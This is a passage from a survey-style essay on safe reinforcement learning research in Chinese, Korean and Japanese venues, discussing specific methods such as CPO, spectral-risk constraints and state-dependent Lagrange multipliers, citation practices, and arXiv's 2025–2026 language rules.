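Most of this subject has English equivalents. Liu, Hu and He reviewed active learning, anomaly detection and related methods in English in *Real-time Safety Assessment of Dynamic Systems in Non-stationary Environments* (2023), before co-writing the Chinese survey. *Safety assessment for dynamic systems*, a broader English survey by Liu, He and colleagues, has a co-author at the University of Alberta. English-speaking engineers call similar work "security assessment" in power systems and "living probabilistic safety assessment" in nuclear plants, although researchers in safe reinforcement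 learning may not recognise these terms.

Chinese researchers continue to publish overviews of the wider subject. *An Overview of Safety Analysis for Complex Engineering Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers how to identify dangerous events and choose safety indicators, as well as models of how accidents develop and the boundaries of safe operation.

### Methods that Chinese groups publish in English

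A group at Peking University around Yaodong Yang has built some of the field's common software. Safety-Gymnasium, which the group presented in English in 2023, extends OpenAI's Safety Gym tasks to several agents and to agents that see only images. It comes with a library of 16 safe-learning algorithms. OmniSafe, which the group described in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, is a shared framework for running and modifying such algorithms. Both came too late for Wang and colleagues' survey, which *Acta Automatica Sinica* accepted in January 2023. Yang also co-wrote Gu and colleagues' review, so the English-language account of the field is partly Chinese work.

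The Peking group applied the same mathematics to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). People judge answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. Training rewards helpfulness and uses a Lagrangian penalty to limit harmfulness only on average, so individual answers can still be harmful.

The risk criteria that Wang and colleagues largely leave out are also a subject of Chinese research in English. Ma, Ma, Xia and Zhao (2022), in *Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only rewards below the mean. Suppose two machines produce these rewards:

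| Machine | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Semivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| B | 8 with probability 0.9, 18 with probability 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |

An ordinary variance penalty is the same for the machines. Semivariance, E[max(0, μ − r)²] for a mean reward μ, is lower for B because B's large deviations are gains.

The difficulty is that μ depends on the policy. If the agent improves its average, some rewards that used to count as acceptable become shortfalls. Ma and colleagues solve this by repeatedly constructing an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward based on the current policy. To first order, that reward is

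r − β[max(0, μ − r)² + 2mr],

where β is the weight on risk and m is the current average shortfall. The last term accounts for the effect of a change in the mean. They tested two algorithms on problems ranging from simple one-step choices to simulated robots. The criterion measures the reward at each step over the long run, so it does not distinguish ten losses in a row from ten spread over a year. For a firm that could survive only the latter, a measure of the whole return would be better.

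Chinese researchers also write surveys in English. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraints* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by the type of constraint, including hard and soft constraints. English readers can find one of the distinctions from Wang and colleagues' survey there, but not its industrial examples.

### What remains only in Chinese

Some original algorithms appeared in Chinese. Zhu, Wu and colleagues published one in 2019 that divides states into safe, critical and dangerous, and stores safe and dangerous experiences separately. A second neural network learns from the dangerous experiences and supplies a penalty to the main one. According to Wang and colleagues, this reduced visits to dangerous states in six Atari games, but training was unstable. Lipton and colleagues had described a close equivalent in English in 2016, in which a separate network predicts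 disasters and penalises actions that lead towards them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) applied an augmented Lagrangian method to the control of an industrial oil pump. The method subtracts two terms from the objective: λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, and a term that grows with the square of that excess. Doubling the excess from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the second term. The technique dates from English-language work of 1969, so only its application here may be new to English readers.

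Most of the material consists of surveys that bring methods together for particular users. *Safety Analysis and Safety-critical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reviews barrier functions for control engineers. *A review of research on robot safety control* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how robots can learn barrier functions in unknown environments and considers teams of ground and aerial robots. *A review and perspective on reinforcement learning for intelligent decision-making* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the process industries. For English readers, *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) is a partial substitute. It emphasises safety constraints and covers both learned controllers and the tuning of conventional ones.

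None of these works clearly contains a safe-learning principle that English-language research missed. What that research may have missed are details of industrial practice, such as which measurements should trigger a correction in a glycol column and how strongly the controller should respond. These details matter to anyone repeating the work at a plant, and English abstracts rarely include them. The distillation study dates only from 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it has been neglected.

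## Safe reinforcement learning in Korean-language venues

Korean groups work with the same constrained MDPs and barrier functions as Chinese groups, and they also publish many of their algorithms in English. *Online Adaptation of Control Parameters with Safe Exploration by Control Barrier Function* (Kim and Son, 2022), a drone study, is one of the exceptions. It was published in Korean in the *Journal of Korea Robotics Society*, with an English abstract and English captions.

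### Tuning a drone behind a safety check

Kim and Son, of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, simulated a Crazyflie, a 27-gram four-rotor drone, following a wave-shaped path despite drag and air disturbances near the ground. A PID controller steers the drone by reacting to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A number called a gain sets the strength of each reaction. The proportional gain multiplies the current error, so if the drone is 0.2 m too low, a gain of 5 produces a correction of 1, and a gain of 10 produces 2. High gains make the drone respond faster but can make it swing back and forth.

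Engineers usually tune the gains by hand. Here a neural network proposes new ones during the flight. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Every proposal goes through the same steps:

1. The controller calculates one command with the proposed gains and another with a default set.
2. A model of the drone predicts the state that each command would produce.
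3. A Lyapunov function tests whether the drone would approach its target, and a barrier function tests whether its tilt and commands would stay within their limits.
4. If the proposal passes, the program keeps whichever gains follow the path better.

The safety filters built on Nagumo's theorem make the smallest correction that keeps an action safe. Kim and Son's check accepts or rejects a whole set of gains, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step. Both can allow dangerous behaviour if the model is wrong.

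In the first test, the drone stayed within its limits and followed the path best with the learned gains. With gains from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to pick trial settings, it completed the flight less steadily. With a fixed, low-performance PID controller, it lost control. The method assumes that its low-performance default gains are at least stable. If the failed controller used those gains, the fallback was unsafe under the test conditions.

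The second test compared Kim and Son's agent with an earlier learning controller that limits low-level variables such as motor commands. With the same type of network and the same reward, Kim and Son's agent reached the score they associate with stable flight after 10 epochs, while the earlier controller took 23. One epoch is 29 million data points. If each point is one command and the drone receives 250 a second, 10 epochs amount to more than 13 days of flying. Kim and Son also take their agent's higher early reward as a sign of safer training, but the reward does not measure how often the drone broke a limit.

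All 29 references are in English, including the sources for the barrier function and safe Bayesian tuning, so the Korean paper applies ideas from English-language research. Its English abstract describes the idea but leaves out the numbers and the failure of the fixed controller.

### Giving the worst costs more weight

In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Dohyeong Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) limit the distribution of an agent's total cost, whereas a barrier function limits individual states. The group, from Seoul National University and Korea University, presented the work in English at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

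A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all possible costs, with the weights rising towards the worst:

R(X) = ∫₀¹ q(u)σ(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the cost X. The weight σ(u) is never negative, never falls as u rises, and integrates to 1. CVaR is the special case in which σ is zero up to a level α and constant above it. Other choices can separate plans that CVaR treats alike:

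| Plan | Four equally likely costs | Mean | CVaR, worst half | Weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 10, 30 | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 10 | 20 | 18 |

A spectral risk measure is hard to use as a constraint because it is not linear. An expected cost follows a Bellman equation, so an agent can compute it step by step. A spectral measure instead weights each outcome by its rank among all outcomes, which changes with the policy. As with CVaR, the best action can also depend on the costs so far, so Kim, Cho and colleagues add the accumulated cost and the current discount to the state. They say earlier methods guaranteed only a locally optimal policy, even for CVaR.

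The solution has two levels. A spectral measure whose weights rise in steps is a weighted average of CVaRs. For instance, the last column of the table is 0.3 times the CVaR of the worst three quarters, plus 0.4 times that of the worst half, plus 0.3 times that of the worst quarter. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns each CVaR into an ordinary average once its threshold is fixed.

The inner problem is to find the best policy for given thresholds. While all limits hold, each update mainly raises the return, and when one is broken, the update mainly lowers the cost. The outer problem is to find the thresholds. With three constraints, three thresholds per constraint and ten candidate values per threshold, there would be a billion combinations to try. The program instead learns a probability distribution over the thresholds and shifts it towards thresholds whose policies achieve the highest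 return without exceeding the limits. It learns the policy and the distribution at the same time.

Kim, Cho and colleagues prove that each level converges to an optimum if the states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite, the step sizes shrink suitably, and some policy meets every constraint with some margin. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for constraints on risk. Smooth weights must be approximated with M steps, which introduces an error of at most Cσ(1)/((1 − γ)M), where C is the largest cost in one time step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and σ(1) = 4, the bound is 400/M. Their navigation tests limit the risk to 2.5, so the bound falls below this limit only if M exceeds 160. CVaR needs no approximation because its weights already form a step.

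They tested the method with CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes, on four navigation tasks and on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. The walking robots had limits on tilt, body height and step timing. In every task, the method earned the highest reward among the methods whose costs stayed under the limits. One of the five rival methods earned more in the navigation tasks but exceeded their limits. Training on one task took 9 hours 52 minutes, compared with 4 hours 44 minutes for the fastest rival and 14 hours 18 minutes for the slowest.

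Kim, Cho and colleagues suggest that the convergence guarantee explains these results, but the experiments do not meet its conditions. The experiments used neural networks instead of tables and, for a fair comparison, removed the accumulated cost from the policy's observations. The training curves also show average costs, which can be under the limit even when the CVaR exceeds it. The results are good evidence that the method works well on these tasks, but weak evidence that it found the best policy.

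### Constraints in place of reward terms

Designers of walking robots often need ten or more reward terms and can spend months balancing the weights. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Yunho Kim, Oh and colleagues at the technical university KAIST kept only three: following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the remaining requirements into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as the robot's body touching the ground, and five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slide. A designer can set a foot clearance of 7 cm directly, whereas a reward weight only has meaning relative to the other weights.

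The agent maximises

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(bᵢ − Cᵢ(π)),

where t sets how sharply the penalty rises near a limit. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost Cᵢ approaches its limit bᵢ. It is undefined above the limit, which is where an untrained robot usually starts. Kim, Oh and colleagues therefore raise the limit temporarily to just above the current cost. If the body touches the ground in 30% of steps and the limit is 2.5%, the temporary limit is 30.05%, and it comes down as the robot improves.

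Researchers trained seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. They changed one reward weight from robot to robot and adapted some constraints to each robot's size and shape. Two of the robots then walked on real stairs, slopes and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one of them, 0.7% of joint-angle readings were out of range, below the limit of 2.5%.

In a small demonstration, fixing three faults in a robot's gait took nine rounds of tuning with rewards and three with constraints. The nine rounds follow one particular sequence of guesses, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much tuning an experienced engineer would need. The robot's velocity error was also higher with constraints at first, at 0.498 compared with 0.359 for a policy trained on rewards alone. It fell to 0.367 only after the group changed the formula for the velocity reward.

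This work uses the mathematics of safe learning mainly to save engineering time. The group says safe exploration is unimportant in a simulator. At 100 commands a second, a 2.5% limit would allow unwanted contact in two or three steps every second, which is far too lenient for a robot working beside people.

### Penalties that depend on the state

A Lagrangian method normally multiplies every cost by the same number, λ. A penalty large enough to keep a robot away from the stairs may then make it too timid in the storeroom. Seo (2025), in *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaces λ with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. The master's thesis, from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, is in English with a Korean abstract. It applies the usual Lagrangian update state by state:

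λ(s) ← λ(s) + β(c − w),

where c is the observed cost, w the limit and β the step size.

Seo builds on *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), an English-language paper that introduced multipliers of this kind. That method compares an estimate of future cost with the limit. Seo instead uses PPO and the observed cost, which removes one source of error but may give less warning. A state just before a collision can have no cost of its own, so its multiplier rises only if the network treats it like states where costs have occurred. In two demonstrations, the trained network produced higher multipliers near obstacles.

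Seo compared the methods on Safety Gym tasks with a simulated car. When the car had to reach a goal, all of them earned similar returns, but the costs of Feasible Actor-Critic fluctuated much more. When it had to press buttons, Seo's method stayed within the limit from about epoch 100, while Feasible Actor-Critic learned little until about epoch 800. That gap may be misleading, because in Seo's earlier experiments an epoch had 30,000 steps for the PPO method and 2,000 for Feasible Actor-Critic. If the comparison kept these settings, Feasible Actor-Critic had collected a fifteenth as much data by each epoch.

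The multiplier network also needs careful tuning. An initial value of 20 worked best in one task but made learning unstable in another. Seo acknowledges that the trained policy can still break its limits and leaves tests in a realistic driving simulator to future work.

Seo and Choi (2025) presented the method at an international robotics conference in *State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers for State-Wise Safety in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) also combines PPO with a state-dependent multiplier, which it credits to earlier work. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work in English.

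### Applications at home, general methods abroad

These examples suggest that Korean venues mainly carry applications and conference reports, while new general methods go to English-language venues. A sample of 11 works, drawn from two Korean-language web searches and from leads to known research groups, fits that pattern:

| Outlet | Language | Applications | General methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean journal or meeting | Korean | 3 | 0 |
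| Korean journal or meeting | English | 2 | 0 |
| International journal or conference | English | 0 | 5 |
| University repository, no other outlet listed | English abstract | 0 | 1 |

Three of the studies are in Korean, including Kim and Son's drone study. Choi and Kim presented another, *Safety-Critical Control of T-Robot with joint angle constraints* (2022), at a Korean control and robotics conference. The third, *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for User Scheduling in UAV-Enabled Communications*, by Jeongwon Kim, Hwang and colleagues, uses constraints to maintain the quality of service for people connected through drones.

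Some papers in Korean venues are at least partly in English. *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant* (Bae, Kim and Lee, 2023) has an English abstract on KoreaScience. *Operational Reliability and Tip-over Prevention for Mobile Manipulators in High-Radiation Environments* (Park, Lee and Park, 2026) was written in English for a Korean Nuclear Society meeting.

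The spectral-risk, legged-robot and multiplier papers present three of the five general methods in international venues. The journal version by Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, and KAIST lists a related thesis, *Applications of constrained reinforcement learning*, as written in English. The fourth method is in *Online Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Tracking* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which was submitted to an international control conference. The fifth is in the repository item, *Sample-efficient and safe deep reinforcement learning via reset deep ensemble agents*, which addresses networks that rely too heavily on their earliest experience.

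The fifth paper, NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), comes from industry and describes a robot whose caution a user can adjust without retraining it. On a 107.4 m course through an office, an agent that maximised average reward collided five times, while the risk-sensitive agents collided once or not at all. NAVER LABS credits Morimura's 2010 paper on return distributions, so this Japanese work, published in English, reached Korean robotics directly.

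The sample is too small to establish the pattern, and the way it was collected favours that pattern, because research groups often become known through general methods published in English. The categories are also debatable, since Kim and Son's check could be used to tune the gains of other machines, which would make their paper a general method published in Korean. A better test would be to collect every reinforcement learning article on KoreaScience over several years and have readers classify each one without knowing where it appeared.

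### What a Seoul lecture teaches

Songhwai Oh's 2026 lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, part of a robot learning course at Seoul National University, has English slides and starts from García and Fernández's two families of methods. For safe exploration, it covers Recovery RL and other methods that use a learned critic to estimate whether an action is safe. For constrained optimisation, it covers constrained policy optimisation, the logarithmic penalty that the KAIST group adapted, and constraints on CVaR or the probability of failure.

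Most of the lecture presents work by Oh's group. A 2022 method in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* assumes that the total cost is normally distributed, so its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.06 for the worst 5%. The agent learns the expected square of the cost to estimate the standard deviation, much as Tamar and colleagues did for returns. A second paper in the same journal reuses old data to learn from fewer trials. The group presented a version for several constraints at NeurIPS in 2023 and the spectral-risk method there in 2024.

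The lecture cites no work in Korean. Kim and Son's drone study would fit under its heading of safe exploration but is not on the slides. This is one lecture by someone who co-wrote several of the papers, so courses elsewhere in Korea may differ.

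## How citation practice makes a safety method standard

One of the methods in Songhwai Oh's Seoul lecture, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), improves a policy in small steps intended to keep its expected cost under a limit. Students now learn CPO, and researchers try to beat it with new methods. It became standard because researchers built a benchmark, released code that ran CPO on it, and included the method in their surveys. Reviewers could then reasonably ask for a comparison with CPO in any new paper.

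### From conference paper to default baseline

Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel presented CPO at ICML in 2017. Wang and colleagues credit it as the first general policy-search method for safe reinforcement learning. Two years later Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, on which other people would test CPO. It had 18 environments, combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A companion repository contained code for CPO, PPO, an older method called TRPO, and versions of PPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty.

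Ray, Achiam and Amodei reported that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the safety constraints in that test, while the simpler Lagrangian versions met them more reliably. CPO still became a standard comparison because anyone who downloaded the benchmark could also download CPO.

In a later survey, Gu and colleagues list trust-region methods with safety constraints, the family that includes CPO, among the main ways to find a safe policy. They also released a repository of major algorithms, with tutorials, so they supplied baselines as well as describing them. In another survey, Zhang and colleagues list constrained policy optimisation first among recent advances for robots.

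Wang and colleagues explain several later methods by what they change in CPO. PCPO improves the reward first and then moves the policy back within the limit. FOCOPS avoids the large matrix inversion that CPO requires, and its inventors reported better results than CPO on simulated robots. P3O replaces the constraint with a penalty and also avoids this inversion. Other researchers thus worked on CPO's weaknesses and cited CPO each time they published a solution.

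The comparison then became routine because software made it easier. The Peking University group produced Safety-Gymnasium (2023), a maintained collection of tasks, and OmniSafe (2024), a library of ready-made algorithms. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a new safe-learning method, cites CPO, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe together.

Comparing a new method with an earlier one takes more work when no library includes the earlier method. *CSPO* (2026) lists 11 earlier methods as baselines on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. With the new method, that makes 108 combinations, or 540 training runs if each combination needs five random starts. Adding another method from a library takes 45 more runs. Adding one that exists only as equations in a Japanese journal takes the same number, but first someone has to read the paper, write the program and convince reviewers that it is faithful to the original.

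### Where CPO stands in 2026

CPO is still a common comparison nine years after publication, though researchers now include it mainly as a reference point. Four other papers from the second half of the year or just before it use CPO in different ways. *SHAPO* (2026) adds its technique to existing algorithms, including CPO, to test whether it improves them. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses rare but high costs, and *RECREG* (2026) develops a form of shielding. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method called CCPO.

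| Work | Month in 2026 | Role of CPO | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | June | One of 11 baselines | Nine from Safety-Gymnasium |
| *SHAPO* | June | One of the algorithms it modifies | Safety Gym and simulated walking robots |
| *SteinGate* | July | A baseline, with two of its variants | Four from Safety-Gymnasium |
| *RECREG* | October | A baseline for shielding | Small tables of states and an Atari game |
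| CCPO | November | One of five main constrained baselines | Four from Safety-Gymnasium |

These examples show that researchers still use CPO, but not how often they leave it out, because a search for CPO finds only papers that mention it. Some recent methods are also closely related to CPO, such as C-TRPO (2025), which *CSPO* places in the same group of second-order methods.

The newer methods usually report better results. CCPO had the lowest average violation rate on three of its four tasks, with a rate below 0.5% on two of them. An old baseline can still be useful for comparison. *SteinGate* uses the same kind of update as CPO, so a difference between their results is more likely to come from the new safety mechanism than from the underlying optimiser.

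Rankings of safety methods still depend heavily on the test. In the *SteinGate* experiments, Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit for long periods. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was the safest baseline and the only one to meet every cost limit at the two harder levels. The tasks and limits differ, so both results can be right. A method that looks weak on the standard benchmark may still suit other problems.

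Tuning can also distort a comparison. The *SHAPO* experiments freeze each baseline's settings and tune only two new ones, which isolates the effect of the added technique but gives the modified version extra tuning. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance. The best of the ten scores will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. A baseline run once with its default setting has no such upward bias. *RECREG* gives its full settings for CPO, including the solver's 15 iterations, so other researchers can check for this problem.

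*CRAX* also compares its speed with that of Safety-Gymnasium, which stopped working as the number of parallel simulations grew. If researchers move to a faster benchmark, the algorithms that come with it will have the advantage CPO had in 2019.

### What three reference lists contain

Reference lists show whether authors who write in Chinese, Japanese or Korean rely on work in their own language. An item counts here as non-English if its main text is not in English, even if the list also gives an English title. An English-language paper by a Chinese group counts as English.

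| Citing work | Language | References | References in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, survey, 2023 | Chinese | 123 | 7 |
| Kim and Son, drone study, 2022 | Korean | 29 | 0 |
| 門垣 and colleagues, two-wheeled robot, 2026 | Japanese | 24 | 1 |

Only eight of the 176 references (4.5%) are in the authors' own language, and not all of them are about safety. Three of the seven Chinese items in Wang and colleagues' survey are general background: a survey of representation learning, a survey of how robots imitate movements, and a breast cancer gene study that Wang and Cheng co-wrote. All three appeared in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, which also published Wang and colleagues' survey.

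The other four concern safe learning itself: the oil-pump and dual-network studies, one on scheduling a small electricity grid, and one on self-driving cars. The oldest dates from 2019. The survey cites 40 works, all in English, as preprints on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its Chinese readers therefore find ten references to arXiv for every one to Chinese-language research on safe learning.

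The count covers only three reference lists, two of them from short technical papers. A low share could mean that researchers overlooked Chinese-language work or that little of it was relevant. Telling these apart would require knowing how many suitable papers existed, since four citations would be thorough coverage of six papers but not of 200.

The same rule could test the English surveys. Gu and colleagues list at least 329 references. If they cited non-English work on safe learning at Wang and colleagues' rate of about 3%, they would have around 11 such references. A total of zero would then suggest a real difference between the two surveys. García and Fernández's 2015 list would be a useful second check because it predates CPO and the benchmarks.

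### Evidence from other fields

The measured share of research in languages other than English depends on the source. According to Slashdot, summarising a report in *Nature*, about 1% of submissions to arXiv are not in English. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014. They reported in 2016 that 35.6% of the 75,513 they found were not in English. The arXiv figure covers only what authors choose to send to one international archive, so it is weak evidence of how many AI papers appear in Chinese journals. The conservation figure covers research on local wildlife, which researchers have more reason to write about in the local language.

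Citations also vary with the country a paper comes from. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) compared the text of nearly 20 million papers, in about 150 fields, with the citations between countries. They found that countries that produce a lot of research increasingly received more citations than the similarity between their work and other countries' work would predict, while others received fewer. This is the closest large study to the problem here, but it groups papers by country rather than language, so an English abstract from Japan counts as Japanese.

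Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024) measured home bias, the extent to which researchers cite work from their own country more than the country's size would predict. China had the largest bias of any major country in nearly every field they studied. This is consistent with the low share of Chinese-language items in Wang and colleagues' survey, because researchers can favour compatriots who publish in English.

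Medicine has the best evidence on what reviews lose when they leave out studies in other languages. Egger and colleagues (1997) matched 40 pairs of clinical trials by first author and date, with one report in German and the other in English. Results were statistically significant in 35% of the German reports and 62% of the English ones, although the trials were of similar quality. Researchers had apparently sent their more striking results to English-language journals. The same could happen in safe learning, where a modest result might go to a domestic conference and a record score to NeurIPS.

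Leaving out studies in languages other than English does not always change a review's conclusion. Jüni and colleagues (2002) examined 50 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. The trials in other languages showed effects that were on average 16% more favourable, but removing them changed the combined result by less than 5% in 29 of the 50. These percentages cannot be used to predict what a survey of algorithms would lose, because an overlooked algorithm may contain an idea that no included paper has, whereas a medical trial adds one more estimate of a known quantity.

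Conservation is a closer comparison in this respect. In 2021, Amano and colleagues screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages and found 1,234 usable studies of conservation measures. Adding them to the English-language literature expanded its geographical coverage by 12% to 25% and its species coverage by 5% to 32%, though the studies tended to have weaker designs. Industrial applications are similarly local, so they are probably where English-language surveys miss the most.

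### Rival explanations for neglect

A method can fail to spread for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Each of the usual explanations predicts something different:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Compare citations before and after a translation | They rise among readers who lack the original language |
| Venue | Compare indexed and unindexed journals in one language | Indexed papers get more citations |
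| Missing code | Add an old method to a current library | Researchers start to use it |
| Bad timing | Find English papers on the same topic from the same year | Researchers neglected those too |
| Weaker results | Run old and new methods with equal tuning | The old method loses |
| Citation habit | Trace repeated errors in references | Later papers copy the same mistakes |

CPO became standard despite weak results on the first major benchmark, so good results are not strictly necessary. *CSPO*'s baselines also include CUP and P3O, which came from Chinese groups that published in English and have code available. A method's country of origin therefore does not prevent it from becoming a baseline.

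It is harder to explain why the Japanese variance algorithm of 2001 did not become standard, but timing is a more plausible reason than missing code or ignorance of the paper. In 2001 there was no shared benchmark for safe learning, and by the time one existed, researchers had turned to neural networks and expected costs. Missing code is a poor explanation because the update takes only a line or two. The paper was not completely unknown either, since Tamar cited it in 2016, a year before co-writing the CPO paper. Language is an even weaker explanation for the neglect of the penalty-avoiding algorithm of Miyazaki and colleagues, which was available in English from 2000.

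Citation habits can make a small early advantage permanent. Suppose two methods are equally good and every researcher can read both papers, but one has two citations and the other has one. Each new paper cites one of them, with a probability proportional only to the citations it already has. On average, the first method keeps two-thirds of all citations indefinitely, and it has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run.

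Repeated mistakes can reveal copied references. In 2003, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined 196 misprinted references to a famous physics paper and found only 45 different misprints. They estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cited the paper had read it. That estimate is probably too low, since someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere. But the method would work well for the 2001 algorithm, which Morimura and colleagues cited with the wrong journal. Any later paper that names the same wrong journal probably copied the reference from theirs.

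One translated paper would rarely be enough to test the effect of language on citations. Suppose a paper gets one citation a year and a translation raises this to two. The expected totals are 5 citations in the five years before the translation and 10 in the five years after, a difference that chance could easily produce. With ten such papers, the totals would be 50 and 100, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce if citations arrived independently. Real citations come in clusters, so a careful study would need more papers.

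### New language rules for preprints

Until recently, authors could post a paper on arXiv in any language if they included an English abstract. According to arXiv's guidance, *Submissions in Languages Other Than English and Multiple-Language Submissions*, the English abstract made searching and keyword extraction possible. Authors could add an abstract in a second language only if it did not need extended characters, a rule that would exclude Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

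arXiv announced a stricter rule on 21 November 2025. Slator, a news site on the translation industry, reported that every paper would need a complete English version, either as the original or as a translation. The first starting date was 1 February 2026, but the rule took effect on 11 February, according to Magron, who writes for the French open archive HAL. Authors may use machine translation if the result is faithful to the original.

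SSRN, a preprint service owned by the publisher Elsevier, went further. According to its help page *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused papers in languages other than English since 1 December 2025, even those with an English title and abstract. SSRN cites a rise in submissions and problems with research integrity.

Volume is a problem for arXiv as well. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited how many papers each person may submit. But non-English papers were only about 1% of the total, so the language rule cannot have removed much of this work. The stronger justification for the rule is that volunteer moderators cannot judge a paper they cannot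 read.

On idrissi.eu, a critic from the mathematics community calls the rule a soft ban on publishing in other languages. The English version must come first in the file, so a poor machine translation may come before a precise French or Russian original. The critic also argues that arXiv could find trustworthy mathematicians to screen papers in French or Mandarin, and notes that arXiv's boards have no members from Africa, South America or Oceania. By the critic's count, Asia has about one of the 11 seats on the Science Advisory Council, although much of the affected research is in Asian languages.

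In safe learning, the rule will have little direct effect on the works most likely to be neglected, because they usually appear in domestic journals and never reach arXiv. It could help authors who do want to post there, because English-speaking readers would get the whole argument instead of only an abstract. Older papers won't benefit unless someone translates them. According to its page on *Translations*, arXiv accepts translations of published work if they are valuable to its readers, but the translator needs the copyright holder's permission, which would apply to an English version of Sato and colleagues' 2001 paper.

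The Decoder reports that arXiv now also requires proof that a computer-science survey has been accepted by a journal or conference, because AI tools had made it easy to mass-produce annotated bibliographies. The policy will reduce the number of poor surveys but also delay good ones. In the meantime, existing surveys will continue to influence which methods newcomers meet first.

In 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology asked that, in principle, at least a third of the representative papers researchers submit for evaluation come from Chinese journals. This encourages researchers to publish in China, though not necessarily in Chinese, since some of those journals publish in English. A safe-learning paper written for such an evaluation may therefore be in English but still not appear at the conferences where reviewers look for baselines.

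### Machine translation and AI search

Machine translation has changed how English-speaking researchers can use Chinese papers. *DiscoX* (2025), by ByteDance Seed and Peking University, tested how well models translated 200 expert texts in seven fields between Chinese and English. The texts averaged more than 1,700 tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the models had to keep terms consistent over several paragraphs. According to Slashdot, the best model scored nearly 77, human experts scored 80, and most of the 20 systems scored below 60.

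Those models are now more than a year old. *HardMTBench* (2026) tested 22 newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese–English texts that require specialist knowledge. It compares these with news and general texts, because easy passages can make good and mediocre translators look alike. These systems also have successors, so a researcher choosing a translator today will probably get better results than the 2025 scores suggest.

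An average score also doesn't show the kind of error that matters most for an algorithm. A fluent translation can still confuse reward with return, or safety with security. According to Slashdot, Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, advises authors to check AI translations, which he calls "good but not good enough". Readers can check a translation against the formulas, which are usually the same in both versions. If the text of the 2001 paper said "variance of reward" but the equation discounted the next state's variance by γ², a reader could spot the mistake.

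Translation helps only readers who already know that a paper exists. AI literature tools could help others find it, or they could repeat old citation habits. In 2024, Algaba and colleagues removed the references from machine-learning conference papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing ones. Its suggestions resembled the original references but favoured highly cited works even more. GPT-4 relied on its training data, whereas current tools search the web, so this result does not describe them. The experiment also did not measure whether GPT-4 omitted papers in languages other than English.

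The cases in the preceding sections would make a good test of whether a tool only repeats the usual citations. A researcher could ask it, without naming anyone, for the earliest method that learns the variance of returns after every step. The usual citations are papers from 2013 and 2018, and a better answer would be the Japanese paper of 2001. Asking the same question in English and Japanese would show whether the answer depends on the language. Each test would need new questions, because a tool could find the answers to old ones in a report that had already discussed them.

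### The case for one scientific language, and its price

A common language saves a great deal of work. Research in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and German would need translation in 30 directions for every reader to use their own language. If everyone also reads and writes English, ten directions are enough. Researchers can also search once, and journals can choose reviewers from anywhere in the world. This has clearly helped safe learning. The Peking group's software, the Seoul group's risk constraints and Morimura's return distributions all reached an international audience because the researchers wrote in English.

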